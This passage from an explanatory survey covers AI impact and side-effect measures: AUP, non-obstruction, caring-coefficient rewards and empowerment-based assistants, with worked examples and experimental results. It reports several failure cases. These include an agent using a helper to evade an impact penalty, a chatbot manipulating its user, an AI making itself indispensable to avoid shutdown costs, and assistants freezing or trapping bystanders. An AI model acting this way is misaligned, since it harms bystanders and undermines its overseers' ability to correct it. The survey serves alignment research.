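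Naiff and Goel, drawing on Armstrong's work, note that an agent can use a helper to get round a penalty on gains in its abilities, but not a penalty on losses. This is a problem for AUP, which penalizes gains to limit the agent's power.

Turner replied to Armstrong that this was the main open problem in measuring impact, but thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power in a way that a helper could not evade. Turner later suggested using the agent's task as the auxiliary goal. An agent can't become much better at its task while appearing no better at it, so a powerful helper would be harder to hide. But the agent could end Bea's bicycle route without getting any better at its task, and the penalty on such gains would then still be zero.

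## Measures based on what other people can attain

AUP can miss Bea's losses because it measures what the agent can do. An alternative is to measure how well Bea could pursue her goals. Turner proposed a condition of this kind, called non-obstruction, in 2020. A year later, *Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, built a similar concern for other people into an agent's reward.

### Non-obstruction

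An AI system is non-obstructive if turning it on leaves a person at least as able to achieve every goal in some set S. For every goal P in S,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off)

V(P, on) is how well the person can expect to do at goal P after turning the AI on, and V(P, off) is how well they can expect to do without it. Both depend on pol(P), the plan the person would follow if P were their goal. Turner allows a tiny loss and suggests looking only a limited time ahead, such as a year.

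An AI that always provides pancakes suits people who like pancakes best, but it obstructs everyone else if they could have had doughnuts or a dog by leaving it off. It doesn't know a person's goal, so it can't choose a different action for each goal. But if it leaves the person in control, their plan will depend on their goal, and so will the result. An AI that gave the person some money and then switched itself off would be non-obstructive for a great many goals.

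Turner wants pol(P) to reflect what people can work out and do, so it need not be the best plan. Suppose an agent adds thirty confusing bus lines and Bea starts taking the wrong one. The agent has obstructed her, even though all her old journeys still exist. A measure based on her best plan would miss this. But a measure based on a realistic plan can also miss losses. If Bea has taste B and has never heard of the bicycle route, she takes a bus worth 4 whether or not the route is open, so closing it doesn't count as obstruction.

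In the original example, let S contain Bea's two tastes, and suppose she always picks her best journey. The table shows what she can attain with the agent off and with it on.

| Change | Taste A | Taste B | Goal obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the blue bus | 10 → 10 | 8 → 8 | None |
| End the bicycle route | 10 → 10 | 8 → 4 | Taste B |
| End the train | 10 → 6 | 8 → 8 | Taste A |
| Leave only the train | 10 → 10 | 8 → 0 | Taste B |

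When Bea plans perfectly, this is the same comparison as in Foster's effective freedom ranking. The condition allows only ending the blue bus. It doesn't distinguish ending the bicycle route from leaving only the train, although she loses twice as much from the second under taste B. Turner also measures the impact on each goal by the difference between the two values, but adding up those differences requires a weight for each goal.

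The result depends on which goals are in S. If we add the goal of riding the blue bus, ending that bus service also counts as obstruction. If S has one such goal for each journey, removing any journey counts as obstruction, and the test is again set inclusion.

Turner had in mind the person who decides whether to turn the AI on, and Bea doesn't make that decision. We could require the inequality to hold for every bystander, but that would forbid almost any change to a city's transport, as London and Heidari's second condition would. The "off" baseline also leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. Turner acknowledged an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive because another AI was about to do the same.

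### Protecting goals that people can already reach

Suppose the routing agent could replace the train with a tram worth 9.9 to Bea under taste A and 20 under taste B. What she can attain would fall from 10 to 9.9 under taste A and rise from 8 to 20 under taste B. Non-obstruction forbids this change. One critic objected that the condition locks in whatever goals people are already well placed to reach, no matter how much they could gain on other goals.

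The critic was most worried about large mistakes. Without the AI, people might devote themselves to one narrow goal, such as a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, and later regret it. If that goal is in S, the AI must leave people at least as able to reach it as they would be without the AI, even if this makes the other goals much harder to reach.

The AI might also have to withhold useful information. Suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows a plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. If it expects people to adopt that plan once they hear about it, it can't tell them.

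Turner agreed that the condition allows only changes that harm no goal in the set, and that an AI could often do better, for example by making people generally more capable. But Turner doubted that people's prospects without the AI would be so uneven. Turner also said non-obstruction was a way to understand why we want AI systems we can correct, not a rule for an AI to follow.

The two later agreed that a small margin would deal with the most likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve 98% of what a person could attain for each goal. The tram would then be acceptable, because 98% of 10 is 9.8.

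This exchange mostly settles whether non-obstruction is a useful idea, but an agent that affects bystanders needs a rule to follow, and the objection still applies to non-obstruction as a rule. If the tram were worth 9 under taste A, the agent would have to reject it even with the margin. The losses that the margin allows can also add up. If we compare each change with the situation just before it, 35 successive changes could more than halve what Bea can attain.

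The critic also raised an objection about pol(P). If an AI assumes that people plan well, it can satisfy the condition while leaving them in a position where one mistake would be disastrous. A new network might be as good as the old one for a Bea who never misses a connection, but leave the real Bea stranded twice a week. This difference would show up under a realistic pol(P), but Turner conceded that we can't work out such a function.

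### What Carey and Everitt proved

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, studied non-obstruction in a simple model of shutdown. An AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then shuts down or carries on. They define three properties:

- **Obedience:** the AI always shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the AI continued.
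- **Caution:** the person can expect at least a neutral outcome if the AI shuts down.

Carey and Everitt call an AI non-obstructive if the person does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down, and if this stays true when the person's goals and behaviour change in certain ways. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves vigilance intact.

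In one direction, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient AI complies. In the other direction, if the AI sometimes disobeys or lets the person's vigilance lapse, we can construct a goal for which those occasions are as bad as we like.

An agent can know what someone wants and still obstruct them. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It understands the user so well that it still shuts down whenever that is best for them. But if the user only wanted the chatbot to obey, they would get a utility of −1 from it, and 0 if it shut down.

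The theorem doesn't require caution, so a non-obstructive AI can make itself indispensable. Suppose Bea could attain 10 before the routing agent arrived. The agent dismantles the old timetable system, leaving the network worth 6 to her while the agent runs it and 2 if the agent shuts down. The agent satisfies Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction, because 6 is more than 2, but not Turner's, because Bea could have attained 10 if nobody had turned the agent on. Requiring caution would also rule this out if we set the neutral level at 10.

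The theorem's guarantee covers whoever can shut the agent down, which Bea cannot do. If the city's officials watch the budget closely and never think about cyclists, the agent can obey them perfectly and still close her route. Designers would also need to know a person's values to check for vigilance or caution directly. Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP could help with caution even when designers lack that knowledge.

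### Rewarding an agent for other people's returns

In *Be Considerate*, an agent finishes its task and other people then go about their own business, as when students take turns in a shared kitchen. The agent doesn't know exactly what they want. It has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability p(V). These can describe different people, different goals that one person might have, or a whole group. At most steps, the agent earns α₁ × r, where r is its ordinary reward. At the last step, when it leaves the world in state s′, it earns

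α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

F(s′) measures how good that state is for other people. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". With α₂ at 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ at 0, it ignores its own reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of F:

- **Expected return:** Σ p(V) × V(s′)
- **Worst-case return:** the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero
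- **Reduced return:** Σ p(V) × min( V(s′), V(s₀) ), where s₀ is the starting state, so that losses count and gains do not

If Bea is the only other person and always takes her best journey, the scores are as follows.

| Change | Expected | Worst case | Reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| End the blue bus | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| End the bicycle route | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| End the train | 7 | 6 | 7 |
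| Leave only the train | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The expected return is the same as Kreps's expected value. By the worst-case return, ending the bicycle route is worse than ending the train, and would be even if Bea had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having taste B.

The expected and reduced returns are equal here because none of the changes helps Bea. Suppose instead that the agent closed the bicycle route but made the train faster, so that the train was worth 14 under taste A. The expected return would be (14 + 4)/2 = 9, the same as if the agent had changed nothing. The reduced return would be (10 + 4)/2 = 7.

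Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that even with the reduced return, an agent might cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. This can happen when one value function covers several people. If Bea's prospects fall from 8 to 4 and Carl's rise from 6 to 10, their total stays at 14, so a value function for the pair shows no loss. Giving each person a separate value function prevents this, because Carl's gain is then not counted. But in *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) suggested a version that averages the value functions before comparing the result with the starting state, which would again count the exchange as harmless.

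The agent can also have a separate caring coefficient αᵢ for each person, and its final reward can depend only on whoever is worst off:

F(s′) = the lowest value of αᵢ × (person i's expected return)

When returns are positive, raising a person's coefficient in this formula can make the agent stop trying to help them. If Bea's return is 8, Carl's is 6 and both coefficients are 1, the agent tries to help Carl. Doubling Carl's coefficient to show more concern for him raises his weighted return to 12, so the agent tries to help Bea instead. In the gridworlds of *Be Considerate*, every step has a reward of −1 and returns are negative, so a larger coefficient has the intended effect. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds two other ways to combine interests: larger coefficients for groups with lower returns, and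 voting within a group.

### One key and two agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their rewards in Craft-World, a small grid inspired by Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box. They need wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and they can leave the key in just two places. If the first agent keeps the key, the second can't make its box.

When the agents took turns, the first agent kept the key if α₂ was 0. With a small positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out. With a large α₂, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, sometimes giving up more reward than the second agent would have given up to do the same. The two agents' total reward was highest at an intermediate α₂.

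In another test, both agents were in the grid at once. The second followed a fixed routine, and the first received its own reward plus α₂ times the second's reward.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Keeps the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key after using it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second agent go first |

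We can work out the thresholds from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile when α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1.

A very small amount of concern was therefore enough to prevent nearly all the harm, but this result depends on how the researchers scored failure. The second agent's −123 includes a penalty of 100 for not finishing. If the penalty had been 10, the second agent would have scored −33 with or without the key, and the first agent would have had no reason to return it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find.

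Concern for one person can also make another worse off. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. An agent with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 takes a longer path around it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent loses 50 by building a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path as well.

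The choice of F also affects what the agent does. In another example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first one decides where to leave it. Under the expected return, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case return, it minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the reduced return, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put one agent at a disadvantage. The reduced return therefore protects existing advantages, which the critic disliked in non-obstruction.

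Because other people's returns affect the reward only at the end, an agent may prefer never to finish if it would leave them badly off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this won't happen with the expected return if the agent's own reward is negative at every step, it can always reach an end state, and γ is 1.

### The agent's own future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a similar bonus based on what the agent itself could do next. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and its value is how reachable that state is, as in relative reachability. The bonus is the average value over all possible tasks, multiplied by a weight β. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so its bonus falls.

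Like the starting-state baseline, this bonus would encourage an agent to take the sushi off the conveyor belt, since some future tasks might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, and count a future task only as far as both agents could do it. In a world without chance, the task's value is the lower of the two agents' values. Tasks that need the sushi are then worth 0, because the customer would have eaten it by default. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in any world without chance, this removes the incentive to interfere.

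The method was tested in several gridworlds. The table shows the average number of mistakes per episode, where a mistake is taking the sushi in the first world or causing a side effect in the others.

| Bonus for | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with a default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

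A world with three boxes was too large for the exact method. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 without any bonus.

*Be Considerate* gives a mail-room example in which a measure based only on the agent's own abilities would miss its effect on others. The agent collects a package and must then leave the only key in one of three places. It can enter every room, so it can fetch the key again from any of them. Of the five other agents, two can enter Room 1, which is nearest, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. An agent rewarded for the number of others who could still collect a package left the key in Room 1 when α₂ was 1, in Room 2 when it was 5, and in the common area when it was 25.

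That reward is a form of the counting rule because it treats a person as equally likely to try any option. Another version also weights each available option by its value.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their expected-return reward with one based on the agent's own abilities. When the agent and the next cook in a kitchen had the same abilities, both rewards led the agent to close the fridge and keep the food fresh. In two other tests, the reward based on the next cook's actual abilities prevented harm better.

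### Beliefs, and agents that do favours

An agent can also reduce what people attain by leaving them with false beliefs. Klassen and colleagues tested this in a kitchen where a person can't see into closed cupboards. A robot saves time by putting all the dishes and utensils in the corner cupboard, but the person then looks for the dishes in their usual place. This lowers the person's return by 7, and someone who checks only one cupboard never finishes. A robot rewarded for the person's expected return, given what they can see, gives up 4 in reward to put everything back where it was. It also walks around a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over, so the person doesn't slip.

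In the last of these tests, one cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it and gets sick, so the robot shuts the door. The person does better because they don't know about something they could have eaten. Most people would rather be warned, but the reward doesn't distinguish between protecting someone by warning them and by hiding something from them.

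Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. They suggest that an agent might eventually infer value functions from behaviour, but this would be difficult for options people rarely use. If Bea takes the train every day, an agent can learn little from her journeys about how much she would miss the bicycle route.

When researchers can identify the harm in advance, they can penalize it without estimating anyone's value function. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed to tempt the agents. But it also reduced the share of favours they granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. The paper also tested automatic checks that alerted agents to errors their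 earlier edits had caused. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents do favours more safely without refusing them.

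## Empowering one person and the effect on bystanders

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, whatever the person's goals are. Designers can therefore use it without listing what people might want, whereas rewarding an agent for other people's returns requires at least such a list. Researchers have used empowerment to train assistants, and more recently to measure how much an assistant working for one person reduces someone else's empowerment.

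### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the idea as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism. It treats the world as a channel for messages. A person sends a message by choosing an action, and an observer reads it from the state that follows. The more the state reveals about the action, the more control the person has. The usual measure of this is mutual information:

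I(A; S) = Σ p(a) Σ p(s | a) × log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, p(s | a) is the probability that state s follows it, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any choice of p(a) can produce.

Suppose Bea has only the train and the bicycle, and both always work. If she takes each half the time, p(s | a) is 1 and p(s) is 0.5, so the logarithm is 1 in both cases and the total is 1 bit. No other split gives a higher total, so her empowerment is 1 bit.

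Now suppose the train fails on half the mornings she tries to take it, and she has to cycle instead. The highest mutual information, which she would reach by trying the train 40% of the time, is only about 0.32 bits. Under the counting rule, she would still have two options.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Bea's four journeys then give her 2 bits of empowerment, any three give her 1.58, and the train alone gives her 0. This measure ranks the sets of journeys in the same order as the counting rule, and it depends just as much on how we describe the options. If the state records only where Bea is at nine o'clock, her empowerment is zero, because every journey ends at work.

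### Control that people actually use

Empowerment depends on what people could do, even if they never do most of it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when everyone follows their actual policy. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the original version "potential empowerment" and illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain peak. The hiker has high potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from. Effective empowerment measures how much the hiker's behaviour uses those trails.

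If Bea takes the train on 90% of mornings and cycles on the rest, her effective empowerment is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

If she always takes the train, it is zero. Her potential empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

The next table applies both versions to the routing agent's changes. It assumes that the state records which journey Bea makes, and that she picks a bus at random when two are equally good.

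| Change | Potential empowerment | Effective, taste A or B equally likely | Effective, taste A certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| End the blue bus | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| End the bicycle route | 1.58 | 1.5 | 0 |
| End the train | 1.58 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Leave only the train | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Effective empowerment can rise when Bea loses her favourite journey. With taste A, she always takes the train while it runs. Without it, she splits her mornings between two buses that she likes less, and her score rises from 0 to 1. Pattanaik and Xu's count of the options that are best under some reasonable preference had a similar fault. Bea's score in the last column is also the same whether she has four journeys or only the train, so it doesn't distinguish Sen's person who fasts from his person who starves.

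### An agent that gives others more choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an agent to help another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They rewarded the helper for the leader's choice, which they measured in three ways:

- **Discrete choice:** the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
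- **Entropic choice:** the entropy of those states, −Σ p(s) log p(s), which is high when many states are about equally likely.
- **Immediate choice:** the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on the leader's own policy. In a world without chance, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. When outcomes are partly random, entropic choice also counts the randomness as choice. If a broken lift takes Bea to one of four floors at random whichever button she presses, her entropic choice is 2 bits and her empowerment is zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures are more practical because a helper can estimate them by watching what happens, while estimating empowerment requires knowledge of the leader's possible actions and a simulator to try them in.

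The first tests of the method used two small grids. In one, a door between the leader and an apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. When the helper looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, it stayed on the switch and the leader got the apple; otherwise it did nothing useful.

In the other grid, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor. A helper that looked only one step ahead, but gave later steps a lot of weight, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. The leader has fewer possible moves in a corridor than in an open room, so blocking the entrance preserved its choices but prevented it from reaching its goal. Looking further ahead fixed the problem in this grid.

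The method also did well in harder tests. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper became about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained with the method protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this was because the measure of the leader's choice changed at every step, giving the helpers constant feedback, while its reward changed mainly when it was caught.

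They also tried a problem with no map, in which a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers who each wanted only two of the kinds. When the helper distributed the resources at random, the consumers failed to get what they wanted in about 34% of attempts. When it maximized the consumers' choice, they failed in 7% to 8%, about the same as with a helper that knew their rewards.

For the foraging and tag games, the researchers used immediate choice, the easiest measure to compute. In both games, the leader's immediate choice was higher when the leader was doing well. But immediate choice measures how undecided the leader is. A leader with one excellent option and three poor ones will take the excellent one nearly every time and score close to zero, so a helper could raise the score by removing the excellent option.

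### Assistants that empower their users

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) had already used empowerment to help people whose goals the assistant didn't know. The assistant's reward was its ordinary reward plus a weight times the person's empowerment. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one was correct. When the true goal wasn't among its candidates, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant had two candidates that included the true goal.

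Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a computer copilot. To save time, they replaced empowerment with a rough substitute, the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulations. Rewarding the copilot for this variance raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly because the copilot kept the craft steady. But when the researchers gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many landing sites within reach but didn't help the pilot land.

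Myers and colleagues found a way to estimate effective empowerment in larger worlds and tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the most cramped kitchen, a simulated cook earned 91 points on average with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' method. They also warned of a problem like the hovering copilot. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

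Maximizing empowerment helps people on average if they are equally likely to want any state of the world. Myers and colleagues proved that under roughly this assumption, and with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on a person's average reward. Ji and colleagues proved a related result for potential empowerment, but also showed that it can fail when some rewards are more likely than others, in which case a state with high empowerment may not help at all. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer to give people influence over things that matter to none of their goals. For example, an agent could raise Bea's empowerment from 2 bits to 10 by taking away all her journeys and letting her choose among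 1,024 wallpapers for her phone.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. They trained it to stop writing when a language model could no longer confidently predict what came next. Predictable text carries little information, so writing it gives a programmer little control. The assistant takes over these routine parts and leaves the decisions to the programmer. The researchers compared it with a model without this training that could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, in a study of 18 people who didn't know which assistant was which.

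| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The empowerment assistant had a higher acceptance rate because it made fewer suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for the empowerment assistant and 21 for the other. This supports the view that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but the study did not measure whether they could do more as a result.

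Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the empowerment of AI agents themselves in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, and found that it correlated strongly with success in three of four kinds of web task. But one model scored high on empowerment while doing badly, because in 40% of its attempts it went to websites outside the test. It had control over many pages, none of which helped with its task. Song and colleagues also note that one strong job offer can be better than several poor ones, which is Sen's objection to counting options.

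All these assistants serve one person or team. Myers and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide whom to empower, and that someone could reverse a sign in the training objective to make an agent disempower a political opponent. An agent can also disempower people without anyone intending it.

### When helping the user costs a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant works for a user in a space they share with a bystander. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, even though the assistant knows nothing about their plans.

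Yang and colleagues measure the harm by comparing two assistants. Let J(π) be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy π. The disempowerment that π causes is

D = J(reference policy) − J(π)

If D is positive, the assistant disempowers the bystander. In the experiments, the reference policy picks each action at random.

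The paper's main theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it takes such actions so much more often than the reference that the bystander's extra loss exceeds any gains from other effects. Suppose each action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits, and the assistant takes a total of 10 more of them than the reference. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit. If all other effects add at most 0.4 bits, D is at least 0.6 bits.

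This shows that the layout of a shared space doesn't alone determine the effect on bystanders, since two assistants could have the same harmful actions available and differ in how often they take them. It is little more than bookkeeping, though, and doesn't predict how often real assistants will meet the condition.

### Four hundred layouts

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, to find out how common disempowerment is. They generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square. When either arrives, their next goal appears somewhere else. Boxes can block their way, and the user starts where boxes can trap them.

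The assistant had one of four levels of ability, with 100 layouts for each:

- **Push only:** it occupies a square and can push boxes next to it.
- **Push and pull:** it can also pull them.
- **No body:** it can move any box at any time without occupying a square.
- **No body, with freezing:** it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective took the bystander's empowerment into account. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

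| Assistant's ability | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull | 56% | 61% |
| No body | 31% | 58% |
| No body, with freezing | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, except for the 96% figure, which has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant for the assistants without bodies but not for those with bodies.

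Most of these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how large the losses were, because any positive D counts as disempowerment, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would disempower them in about half of the layouts, and five of the eight rates are within 11 percentage points of 50%. Where the rate was 27% or 31%, the bystander did at least as well in most layouts as with a random assistant. Only the 96% rate is clear evidence, on its own, of a strong tendency to harm bystanders.

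Greater ability sometimes reduced harm. When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the rate was 56% with a body and 31% without one. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

In the worst layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another, which could also pull boxes, built a narrow passage out of them and stood in it. An assistant without a body left a box where it was, trapping the bystander in a corner where the user never needed to go.

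### Why one assistant froze the bystander

Being able to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96% for the assistant that inferred goals, while the other assistant's rate stayed low. According to Yang and colleagues, the bystander's movements get in the way of an assistant trying to bring the user to an inferred goal. Freezing the bystander prevents this, so the assistant did it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

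The other assistant had much less reason to do this because its reward already allows for the bystander's movements. When the researchers calculated the user's empowerment, they assumed that the bystander moves at random.

If this explanation is right, the bystander was protected because the assistant had a crude model of their behaviour, so the result doesn't show that empowerment is a safe objective for bystanders. An assistant with a better model might predict that this bystander was about to block the user, and freezing the bystander could become worthwhile again.

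### Adding the two people's empowerment

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where each person had to collect a key before a goal would count. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Rewarding the assistant for the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

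The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. Someone therefore has to decide how much help the user should give up. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, and acknowledge that the measure does not determine what the weights should be. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each could take.

Even if a measure weights everyone equally, one person can lose a great deal. Each doubling of the number of states a person can reliably reach adds one bit to their score. If the user goes from 4 states to 16 and the bystander goes from 4 to 1, the sum stays at 4 bits, although the bystander no longer has any choice. A measure would prevent this exchange if it compared each person with their own starting point and ignored gains, as the reduced return in *Be Considerate* can do.

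### The bystander who never varies

Yang and colleagues' definition has the same problem that gave Bea zero effective empowerment when she always took the train. Their bystanders follow a path-finding program that heads straight for the goal. An observer who knows the state, including the goal, can predict nearly every move, so the moves carry almost no information. If the researchers had applied their formula literally, the bystanders would have scored close to zero in every layout, and no assistant could have lowered their scores by much.

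The experiments avoid this because the program that estimates empowerment doesn't use the bystander's real policy. It works as follows:

1. It makes the bystander take one particular action while everyone else acts at random.
2. For two more steps, everyone acts at random, including the bystander.
3. It records the square where the bystander ends up.
4. It repeats this many times for every action, then calculates how much the first action reveals about the final square, giving each action equal weight.

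If a bystander always walks the same way, the measure still counts the other ways they could have walked. This is a sensible fix for a measure of options, but the result is neither effective nor potential empowerment.

The estimate therefore ignores what the assistant is about to do. Suppose the assistant is standing beside a doorway and will step into it whenever the bystander approaches. The bystander can't get through, but the estimate assumes that the assistant will move at random, so it counts the doorway among the bystander's options. It reflects the obstruction only once the assistant is in the way.

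Giving every action equal weight can also let duplicate actions lower the score. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a case in which many actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. With equal weights, the mutual information is about 0.07 bits, while true empowerment is 1 bit, because a person could choose the unusual action half the time. An estimate like this would give Bea much less control if she had a train and fifty identical buses than if she had a train and one bus, which no reasonable measure of her options should do.

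The estimate also covers only the bystander's position after three steps. In the layouts with keys, an assistant could keep the key out of a bystander's reach but leave them free to walk around nearby. The bystander could then reach no goals, but the score might hardly change. Yang and colleagues also recorded the bystanders' rewards in some of their tests, which matters because a fall in both the score and the rewards is better evidence of a real loss than a fall in either alone.

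### A random assistant as the baseline

Yang and colleagues describe their random reference policy as "no assistance", but a random assistant still pushes boxes around, sometimes trapping people and sometimes freeing them. The choice of baseline therefore changes the result for the bystander in the corner. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the box where it was, so the trained assistant had no effect relative to inaction. It did disempower the bystander relative to the random policy, since a random assistant would sooner or later have moved the box.

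The random baseline can also hide harm. The figures below are invented totals of a bystander's empowerment over 50 steps, without discounting.

| Bystander's starting position | Assistant does nothing | Random assistant | Trained assistant | Loss compared with nothing | Loss compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Free | 50 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −10 |

In the second row, the trained assistant gets in the bystander's way for part of the episode. But a random assistant would have done so for longer, so the bystander has gained under Yang and colleagues' definition.

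Changing what the assistant can do also changes the baseline, which is an assistant that acts at random. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's baseline score and makes a trained assistant look better by comparison. The 31% and the 27% in the table of results therefore use different baselines, and the 27% might have been higher if the random assistant had never frozen anyone.

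Doing nothing is also an imperfect baseline, because an assistant with a body might start in a corridor and block it for the whole episode. Removing the assistant from the grid would be closer to what most people mean by "no assistance", and researchers could easily report that comparison alongside the others.

The choice of baseline would matter even more for the routing agent than it does in a grid. A random routing agent would open and close services all day, so an agent that permanently ended Bea's train and bicycle route but ran the buses on time might well count as having empowered her by comparison.

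## A human power measure built from axioms

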